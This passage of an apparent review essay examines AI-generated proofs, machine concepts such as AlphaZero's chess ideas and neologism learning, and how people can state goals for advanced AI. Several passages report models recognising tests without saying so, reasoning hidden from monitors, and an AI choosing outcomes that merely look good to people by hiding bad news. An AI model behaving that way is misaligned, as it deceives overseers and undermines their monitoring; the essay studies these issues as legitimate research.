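Tao's own rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. He wrote this in August and warned that such a proof of a major result might come soon.

De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* gives a philosophical argument for a similar view. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Experts could understand a proof and pass it on, and anyone with enough training could in principle work through it alone. Proofs therefore gave people "non-testimonial reasons to believe" a theorem, meaning they did not have to take someone's word for it. Formal proofs are better at excluding mistakes, but a computer can check them even if nobody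 understands them. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of such proofs may make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

The part about trust is less convincing than the part about understanding. Anyone can download the Lean files and run several independent checkers on them. They have to trust the software, just as readers of long human proofs have to trust other people. A commenter on the blog of the mathematician Persiflage points out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof. Proofs written for people can also contain errors. McBurnett describes a rival 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed.

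De Toffoli and Duede have a strong case on understanding. Shortly after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). The hypothesis is proved, but most people who hoped to learn something from a proof haven't yet done so.

The obvious reply is that mathematicians can learn it now. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagrees, because an author can now have a proof without understanding it, and throwing this one away would have helped nobody. Persiflage concludes that "now the work on RH can begin," comparing the proof to a book that Alpöge found in a vast library and that everyone can now try to read.

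Weinreich doubts that reading will be enough, because mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, and they need that understanding to develop the ideas further. This is probably true of most people, but digesting a proof also involves a lot of writing, as in Tao's post. Weinreich even proposes letting mathematicians become co-owners of a published paper by showing that they understand it as well as an author would, which assumes that understanding can come later.

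The Jacobian counterexample supports Persiflage's view, since people could explain most of what seemed miraculous about the formula soon after they saw it. But it was a much easier case, because an idea is easier to find in a few lines of algebra than in 76,000 lines of code.

### Has anyone gained a concept?

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) points out that Tao's five stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove, and asks where new concepts come from. Gangloff distinguishes two possible results of working on a hard problem: an example or construction that settles it, and a new kind of object that reorganises the subject.

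The second kind is much rarer. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved with arithmetic and roots. For example, $x^5=2$ has the solution $\sqrt[5]{2}$, but no solution of $x^5-x-1=0$ can be written this way. Évariste Galois explained the difference by attaching to each equation a group, the set of ways to rearrange its solutions without changing the relations between them. Mathematicians then found groups useful far beyond equations.

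Gangloff argues that current AI systems mostly produce examples and constructions. The Jacobian counterexample fits this description well, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't, because the hypothesis is about infinitely many numbers and no single example could prove it. Gangloff also credits AI with deduction and some transfer of ideas between fields, and so far the proof seems to consist of a very large amount of both. It shows that AI can go much further without a new kind of object than many people expected, but not yet that AI can create one.

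Benson-Tilsen expected AI to form few concepts as useful as human ones, and that has also held up so far. He said he would be impressed, for example, if a model were the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature, which geometers use all the time. None of the 2026 results described here has given mathematicians a definition of that kind. The best candidate is the chain of theta lifts that imitates repeated zeros, and Alpöge supplied part of the thinking behind it.

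The size of the proof is not evidence for or against new concepts. Its 1.5 million definitions and other statements may include a few excellent concepts, but so might the 39,800 definitions that Benson-Tilsen's short program would print. The shorter versions are more interesting because good definitions save space when a proof uses them repeatedly, which is Cao and Yang's test of amortized compression. But deleting unneeded parts also shortens a proof, so we would have to know whether good definitions or deletions account for most of the saving.

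Alpöge expects simplification to produce concepts. McBurnett quotes his view that a real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment", and that the proof could help people find a better one. This process was slow for Galois's ideas. He died in 1832, his main papers appeared in 1846, and his theory reached a textbook only in the 1860s. The same process may now take far less time with AI doing much of the rewriting, although people will still have to learn the result.

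## Can people learn a concept that a machine has and they lack?

Mathematicians can read the AI proofs of 2026, even if they find it hard, because a proof is a text. A chess program's moves give people much less to read, and whatever it has learned about chess is spread over a huge collection of numbers. If the program plays well partly because it has concepts that people lack, somebody has to find those concepts in the numbers and put them in a form people can study.

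### Two overlapping vocabularies

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, $H$ and $M$. Most researchers who study the insides of AI systems look for human concepts there, which limits them to the overlap. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that the machine has and humans lack, $M-H$.

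Their best-known example from that region is AlphaGo's move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. But a program can also find a surprising move by calculating further than people can, so the move doesn't by itself show that the program has a concept they lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They study the last two together, which makes sense if the aim is to help people play better, but only the third could fill a conceptual gap.

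Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on that study, also co-wrote the position paper that proposes new words as a bridge between the circles. Hewitt, Kim and their colleagues treat understanding AI as a communication problem. People need to tell machines precisely what they mean, and they need a way to refer to what machines have learned. A good new word is specific enough to convey a precise meaning but general enough to reuse in many contexts. For example, "a good answer" gives a model very little guidance, while a word for "a 43-word answer about tiramisu" would rarely be useful.

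A new word could name a concept that people already have, as "sexual harassment" did for the women in Carmita Wood's group. It could also let people steer a model, which requires only that the model respond to the word in the right way. The person doesn't have to learn anything, just as someone can press a button on a washing machine without knowing what the program does. Finally, a new word could help give a person a concept they lacked, which is what has to happen for AI to supply missing concepts.

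### Teaching a model a new word

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the proposal on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary. The model represents every token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the new token starts with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
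2. They collect questions that end with a request for a certain kind of answer, such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. A stronger model writes answers that have the quality they want, such as being one sentence long. They pair each of these with one of Gemma's normal answers.
3. An automatic procedure adjusts the new token's embedding until the model tends to give the first kind of answer. It changes nothing else in the model.
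4. The researchers ask the model what the new word means.
5. They put the model's description into the request in place of the new word, and check whether the answers come out the same. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

They used 700 questions with three answers each for training, and another 100 questions for testing. To score a word or description, they measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

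$$\frac{\text{result} - \text{usual behaviour}}{\text{training examples} - \text{usual behaviour}}.$$

A score can exceed 100% because a word may have a stronger effect than the examples had.

| What the examples had in common | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
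| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Great length | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven qualities tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well, except for long answers. Several of Gemma's descriptions were also surprisingly good. For example, one word stood for wrong answers. Nobody had given Gemma that definition, but it described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

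The oddest result came from an early experiment with one-sentence answers. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word, and the researchers assumed this was a mistake. They tried it anyway. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes

$$\frac{15.8 - 42.9}{1.2 - 42.9} \approx 65\%$$

of the gap. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on machines.

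Asking for "a record answer" made no difference, so it is unlikely that just any strange word would shorten answers as "lack" does. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that plainly asking for a single sentence did not produce the same clipped tone, so "lack" conveyed something that the obvious English description missed. But people already have a concept of terseness, so the machines' unexpected word for it is a difference in vocabulary.

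Other synonyms seem to reflect the existing word that the new word was copied from. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". A model's account of a new word may therefore partly describe the word it was copied from, which is a good reason to insist on plug-in evaluation.

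Another problem with the long descriptions is that Gemma's answers could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and the researchers tested a summary of those answers written by Gemini-2.5-Flash. With the word for using "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini simply noticed how often Gemma was saying "like". So the average of 83% is good evidence that the transcripts contained the information, but weaker evidence that Gemma could explain the word.

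The researchers chose all seven qualities and could describe them in English. They came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state this definition, but probably can't tell by reading which answers meet it. Gemma produced qualifying answers 67% of the time when it had learned the word, and 28% of the time when it had only seen five examples in the prompt. A person could therefore use the word to steer Gemma towards these answers, but still would not know what the answers have in common.

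### Words that models coin for a partner

In these experiments people chose what each new word should mean. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, let vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text, coin their own words. One model saw ten pictures and described one of them, and a second model had to pick out the right picture from the description. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

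When the first model could use only one word, it sometimes made one up without being asked. OpenAI's GPT-4o called one photograph "Surfdog" and another "Laptopcat". The model used new words for 64% of pictures of simple geometric objects and 46% of flags, but almost never coined any when it could use two words. One of the four models, Qwen, coined none. Pixtral coined the most for flags and photographs, but its partner, a second copy of Pixtral, was right only 9% to 14% of the time, so a model that coins words evidently may not communicate well with them.

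When the researchers asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language first, a partner who knew about the language identified 89% of the flags from descriptions of about ten characters. The figure was 79% for ordinary English of the same length. So models can coin words that a partner can use.

It is less clear whether the words expressed new concepts. The invented dictionaries had between 9 and 13 entries on average, about one for each picture, so many of the words were closer to names for individual pictures than to categories. "Surfdog", for example, fails the position paper's standard for this reason. Other words were more reusable. GPT-4o defined "zorp" as a cylinder with a matte finish and "plok" as a small cube, then defined "snarp" as a zorp and a plok close together. Anyone can understand "snarp" from this definition, so at most it fills a lexical gap.

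Carmeli and colleagues also tested 15 people on one-word descriptions of flags that GPT-4o had written in its concise language. Without the dictionary, the people were right 43% of the time, about the same as the average for the four models. A second GPT-4o, also without the dictionary, was right 71% of the time. Models of the same kind seem to share associations that help them guess what a coined word means. The people had no dictionary to learn from, so their lower score does not show that they could not have learned the language.

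### How foreign are a machine's concepts?

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts appeared in the network during training. Human and machine concepts therefore overlap a lot, at least in chess. Self-play could easily have produced concepts that no chess player would recognise, so the overlap is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The rules of the game seem to have been enough to lead people and a machine to many of the same ideas.

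The overlap may differ between parts of a network. In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied an 18-layer chess model that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). At layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, they tried to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a position showed each of six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They were right up to about 85% of the time near the start of the network, but typically only 50% to 65% of the time by layer 15.

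Lomasov and colleagues conclude that better play comes with increasingly alien representations. A simpler explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has computed where the knight should go, it may no longer need to encode the reasons. The method can show that a human concept has become harder to find, but not that a machine concept has replaced it.

The researchers also tested 240 positions from Chess960, in which the pieces start in random places, so memorised openings don't help. Their summary says accuracy dropped by 10–20%, but in their main table it fell by only about 1 to 12 percentage points. The drop could mean that the model relies on familiar patterns, as they argue, or that the detectors do, because the researchers had trained them on ordinary chess.

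Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire is much more optimistic about how well people can understand networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the units in its last layer seemed to make sense, and researchers thought networks packed unrelated concepts together. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata also believes people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, large machine-only regions may be rarer than the picture of two circles suggests. But this is an informal essay, and a unit that people can interpret may still be part of a combination they can't.

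### Finding chess concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero. They started with positions in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. The two versions differed only in what AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many ways the game could continue. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse ones it had also considered. Suppose $z_t^+$ is the list of numbers in one layer of the network after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ is the same for a worse line. They looked for a list of weights $v$ such that

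$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step, with as many of the weights as possible equal to zero. For example, if the numbers were (5, 2, 7) on the preferred line and (3, 2, 8) on the worse one, the weights (1, 0, 0) would give scores of 5 and 3. The real lists have up to 16,384 numbers. Each $v$ was a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's plan increased and the alternatives did not. (They also looked for things that a good plan avoids.)

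This produced far too many candidates, and some were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers first filtered the candidates by whether they could be taught. For each one, they found other positions where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's plan. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

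For the concepts that passed, the student trained briefly on a small set of examples and then did as well on new ones as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. It learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Finding a concept can thus take far more work than learning it from someone who has it, as with the new primitives in Cao and Yang's account.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the basic patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it better than the same number of human patterns did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

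Grandmasters may know a concept but rarely find it worth using, so its absence from their games doesn't prove that they lack it. The first filter would also have removed any machine concept too strange to teach by example. The study can therefore show that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, but not what share of them people could learn.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four students all held, or had held, world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

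| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last improvement as 6%, but by its own counts it was about 9 percentage points. Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

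In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move justified the apparent loss of time because it weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points for 6 by the usual count. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has moved, but losing otherwise. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a slow queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, and called the second plan useful but "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

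Schut and colleagues didn't tell the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together, and they had no names for the concepts. They describe this concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but say that the description may not capture its depth and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Every part of the description is a familiar chess idea. The grandmaster seems to have picked up a sense of when to combine these ideas, against the normal rules about protecting valuable pieces. This resembles Carey's kangaroo example, where someone can think "the same kind of thing as that one" before they can say what makes it that kind.

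The evidence that they learned these concepts is still fairly weak. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error must be at least 0.3, because scores change by whole puzzles, and they rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies.

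A bigger problem is that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that such strong players already look for moves that are not obvious. This is reasonable, but an experiment could test it. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The case that the grandmasters learned the concepts would be much stronger if they had also tried new puzzles on concepts they had not studied, and improved less on those.

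Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It is the best evidence described here that a person can learn something a machine discovered and use it in new cases without the machine's help. It is weaker evidence that people can learn a concept they lack, since the players may have learned a new use of concepts they already had. It also comes from some of the best chess players in the world, whom the researchers chose partly because AlphaZero's ideas might be just within their reach.

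Nobody gave the grandmasters a new word, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped. Experiments suggest that it might have, because people learned ordinary categories more easily when the categories had names. A name would also make it easier for grandmasters to discuss the idea with each other.

### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to translate what happens inside a model directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, turns a list of internal numbers $h$ into a written description. The other copy, $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training makes the result,

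$$R(V(h)),$$

as close to $h$ as possible. The description is the only link between the two copies, so it has to carry the information.

The descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, they included a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

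Good reconstruction would not prove that ordinary sentences can convey everything in the numbers, in which case people might not need new words to understand machines. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to interpret, and both copies come from the same model. The copies could rely on odd associations, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack", and rebuild the numbers from a sentence that means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check their case studies with other methods.

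Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, shows concepts from a model's middle layers as words from the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. A concept without its own word could presumably appear only as scattered, related words, which a reader might easily mistake for noise.

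In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already uses tools that do this as the basis for monitoring its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

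These tools can be very useful without teaching anybody a new concept. A person who monitors a model mostly wants to know whether it is deceptive or has detected that it is being tested, and people already have concepts of deception and tests. To test whether a translation conveys a machine concept, researchers could give a person the description and some new cases, and see whether the person sorts them as the model does. Plug-in evaluation already does this with a second copy of the model as the reader.

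## If an AI reasons past human concepts, can people still say what they want?

AlphaZero may have chess concepts that no human player has, but people can tell it what to do without those concepts because the rules of chess determine who has won. Similarly, mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody has proved it. The formulation claim is about problems with no such rule or statement, where people would have to use ordinary words to tell an AI what they want.

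### The argument

Conitzer argues through stories about ants and does not set out premises, but the reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. People frame a request in the concepts they have.
2. For some problems, those concepts do not separate good outcomes from bad ones.
3. So for those problems, no request that people can make picks out the good outcomes.
4. An adviser's wider concepts do not by themselves change the concepts of the person who asks.
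5. So the problem stays unformulated, however able the adviser is.

To put step 3 more exactly, let $x$ and $y$ be two outcomes, and let $c(x)$ be the fullest description of $x$ that the person could give or understand. If $c(x)=c(y)$, then any request $r$ that depends only on such descriptions treats the two outcomes alike:

$$r(c(x)) = r(c(y)).$$

If $x$ is wonderful and $y$ is terrible, an adviser who delivers either has done what the person asked.

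In step 2, only one of $x$ and $y$ is good for a person who cannot tell them apart. The natural explanation is that the person would care about the difference if they understood it. For example, a toddler who cannot tell antifreeze from juice still has a reason not to drink antifreeze.

### Asking for better air

In the 1840s most British doctors and reformers believed that cholera came from miasma, the bad air that sewage and other rotting matter give off. Suppose Londoners could consult an adviser that knows everything about disease and does whatever they ask. They ask it to remove the bad air that causes cholera.

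The adviser could flush the city's cesspits into the Thames, where water companies collect drinking water. Or it could carry the sewage away in pipes and release it well downstream. Either would clear the air in people's homes and so satisfy the request. But cholera spreads mainly through water contaminated with infected people's waste, so only the pipes would save lives.

London tried both. For a time in the 1840s and 1850s, the authorities banned cesspits in towns and sent waste from houses and streets straight into rivers (*Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*). This was still going on in 1857, when the medical officer R. Barnes reported that the waste of "many thousands" of Londoners had moved from cesspools to the river within 18 months (*Is the Thames Pernicious?*). Edwin Chadwick, the most influential reformer, knew that this polluted the water, but he called the harm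 almost "inappreciable" compared with the illness that came from leaving filth in crowded districts (quoted in *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866*).

Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49, more than twice as many as in 1832. The flushing probably made this worse, but it is hard to say by how much, because the city had also grown and many people drank from polluted wells anyway. The evidence about the water itself is much clearer. In 1854 two companies supplied the same streets in south London. One had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, and the other had not. The physician John Snow counted deaths over the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, and found 98 in the 26,107 houses that drank the cleaner water and 1,263 in the 40,046 houses that drank the dirtier water. The death rate per house was therefore

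$$\frac{1263/40046}{98/26107} \approx 8.4$$

times as high with the dirtier water, among neighbours who breathed the same air.

In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament funded a network of London sewers designed by the engineer Joseph Bazalgette. They carried most of the sewage to outfalls east of the city. London's last big cholera epidemic, in 1866, mainly struck an eastern district that the new sewers did not yet serve. *Causal narratives in public health* notes that when Bazalgette died in 1891, the press praised him for saving many lives. That was fair, although water companies also deserve some credit for moving their intakes. Robert Koch isolated the cholera bacterium only in 1884, nearly 20 years after the main sewers opened.

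The same wrong idea led to a policy that probably killed people and to one that saved them. This supports step 2 for requests about bad air. But Londoners could have made a better request with concepts they already had, such as "Stop people dying of cholera", which distinguishes the two policies. An honest adviser could also have told them that the disease came from sewage in their water, which they would have understood. They had asked for the wrong means to an end they could easily state. The argument is much more worrying if people cannot state the end either.

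### What a wish refers to

Londoners wanted their families to be safe, not just to believe they were. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this ordinary feature of wishes is a central difficulty for AI. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) points out that people care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees and other people, and about how those things really are. For example, you may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if you will never find out.

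To help someone, an AI therefore has to work out what their concepts refer to in the world, and some refer to nothing. If you want ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, the AI cannot make them happy. It could convince you that they are happy, but you didn't ask for that. In Wentworth's view, the AI has a problem whichever picture of the world it uses, because it would inherit the mistakes in yours, and its own may not include the things you care about.

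de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes how this could happen to an AI's own goals. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, and it is no longer obvious what the goal requires. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains, so de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

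The proposed solution is to translate the goal into the new model. Let $U$ give a value to each state in the old model, and let $\phi$ match each state in the new model with a state in the old one, or with a mixture of several. Then $U(\phi(x))$ gives a value to every new state $x$. In de Blanc's test, an AI's old model was a corridor with four positions, and its goal was to stand at the right-hand end. Its new model had five positions. A program searched for the $\phi$ that let each model predict the other as well as possible. It matched each end with the same end in the old model, and the new middle position about equally with the two old middle positions, so the AI's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

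That is the sensible answer, though de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also has the same limit as step 3. If $\phi$ matches two new states with one old state, both get the same value, even if the person who set the goal would care about the difference. This won't always matter. For example, physicists have redefined temperature several times without affecting anyone's wish for a warm bedroom.

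### Recognising a good outcome

People can often recognise what they cannot describe, as a parent does when a crying baby calms down. An AI could therefore show people several possible outcomes and let them choose. If this works, step 1 is false, or at least unimportant, because people can choose what they want without having a concept of it.

But nobody can inspect a whole world. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows you pictures of possible futures, some of which include a genocide in a faraway country. You would rank these futures low if you saw the mass graves, but you probably would not see them unless they were in the news. The AI might conclude that you prefer futures in which nobody reports the genocide. Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, makes the general point that looking good to people is different from being good.

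People could recognise the better policy only after somebody had thought to collect the right numbers. Londoners who judged by smell could have been happy with the flushed cesspits. The official statistics were little help at first, because they recorded only what believers in bad air thought important, such as how high the ground was. In 1853 William Farr, who published them, started recording where victims got their water, after he became interested in Snow's theory (*Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*). By 1857 the physician Thomas Hawksley thought that Snow, Farr and others had almost proved that water could carry cholera (Hawksley, in *Proposal for the Drainage of London*). *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?* reports that bowel complaints among customs officers on the Thames fell in 1858, even though the river was filthier than before.

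Expert work is also hard to judge. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth describes a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI how to align more powerful AI would be like this client. They might misunderstand a good answer or accept a bad one that looks right. They might never notice the mistake and so have no reason to try again. A more expert AI would not solve this, so he advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, and even a partial understanding should help.

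A reviewer of the post objects that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it, since otherwise anyone who solved alignment would be unable to convince other people. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that AI should start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, which could then help with more conceptual research. This is a good plan where such checks exist. Mathematicians could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood it, but they already knew which statement they wanted to prove, and checking a proof does not show that people asked for the right theorem.

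Recognition therefore works best when success shows up in something people already track, such as the number of deaths, and when they can recover from failure. It fails when a bad outcome looks fine to everyone who lacks the relevant concept.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

An AI may not need a request. Londoners fled from cholera, paid doctors and nursed their sick children, so an AI could easily have worked out that they cared more about survival than about smells. It could then have protected their water without being asked. This would also bypass step 1.

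De Font-Reaulx acknowledges in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions reveal, and proposes inferring some of their values from other values they hold. For example, someone who fears cholera because it kills people would presumably also want protection from a deadly disease that nobody has heard of.

However, behaviour depends on beliefs as well as wants. Susannah Eley, a widow in Hampstead, liked the taste of water from the Broad Street pump in Soho so much that she had it brought every day. In 1854 sewage contaminated the pump, and she died of cholera. An AI that gave her more of what she chose would have sent more water, but a better one would have realised that she thought the water was safe. That inference is easy because almost everyone wants to avoid cholera. It is harder to learn how much someone values the happiness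 of strangers whom none of their choices will affect, one of Wentworth's examples.

People may be unable to say what they want when the outcome is strange. In one of his stories, Conitzer imagines a council of humans who decide what ants would want if they understood human science. The members can observe the ants as much as they like, but they disagree about how to interpret what they see. They might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer points out that this would reflect the council's own ideas about what is good for ants more than what the ants want. Ants avoid familiar ways of being crushed, so we can infer that they would avoid a new one. But we can't infer from anything they do whether they would like time to pass more slowly.

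### Asking for what you would want if you understood more

People could also make an indirect request. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B, which Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, his *volition*. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree.

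According to this reply, step 3 is false. People can say "Do what we would want if we understood this" using only concepts they already have, and in doing so they may refer to an outcome they cannot describe. Similarly, the boy in the *Meno* used the phrase "the side of a square twice as big" to refer to a length he had no number for.

An indirect request also leaves room for people to change their minds. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, considers what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had given orders to a superintelligence. They might have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have been bound by that request. The Greeks would have done much better to ask for what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments.

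But Arbital concedes that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. People who learn the same facts in a different order, or from different teachers, may end up wanting different things. It also matters how far the improved wish is from the present one, which Yudkowsky calls its *distance*. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained, as Fred would about the box. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before they agreed. At a long distance, they could not understand their own improved wish.

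The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that such a distant wish is really the person's own. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses choices such as having a first child or, in an imaginary case, becoming a vampire. You cannot know beforehand what either would be like for you, and either may change what you care about. If all your friends have become vampires and say they love it, they may be sincere, but they are judging by a vampire's preferences. Paul argues that you cannot choose rationally here in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one you prefer.

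Learning a concept rarely changes a person drastically. Wendy Sanford learned about postnatal depression in 45 minutes, and it is hard to imagine her earlier self objecting. But suppose a concept took decades to learn and changed how people saw almost everything. Those who had learned it might all want something that repels everybody else. An AI that acted on their wishes would be doing what the rest of us would want if we understood the concept, but we might still reasonably feel that we hadn't been consulted.

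Conitzer thinks much depends on whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent AI could perhaps discover what is right without consulting anybody. But he asks what we should do if the right thing turned out to be gradually replacing humanity with a society of lizards. The AI would then know what is right, but people would still want something else.

### Learning the concept first

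Perhaps the AI should teach people the concepts they lack and then ask them what they want. Step 4 would still be true, because the AI's having a concept does not by itself give that concept to anyone else. But step 5 would no longer follow, because the AI could teach it to them.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. Young children, for example, think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even if they have just watched someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child like this find it hard to agree on a fair division of the juice until the child learns about volume a few years later. The new words for machine concepts that Hewitt and colleagues propose could help people and AI in a similar way.

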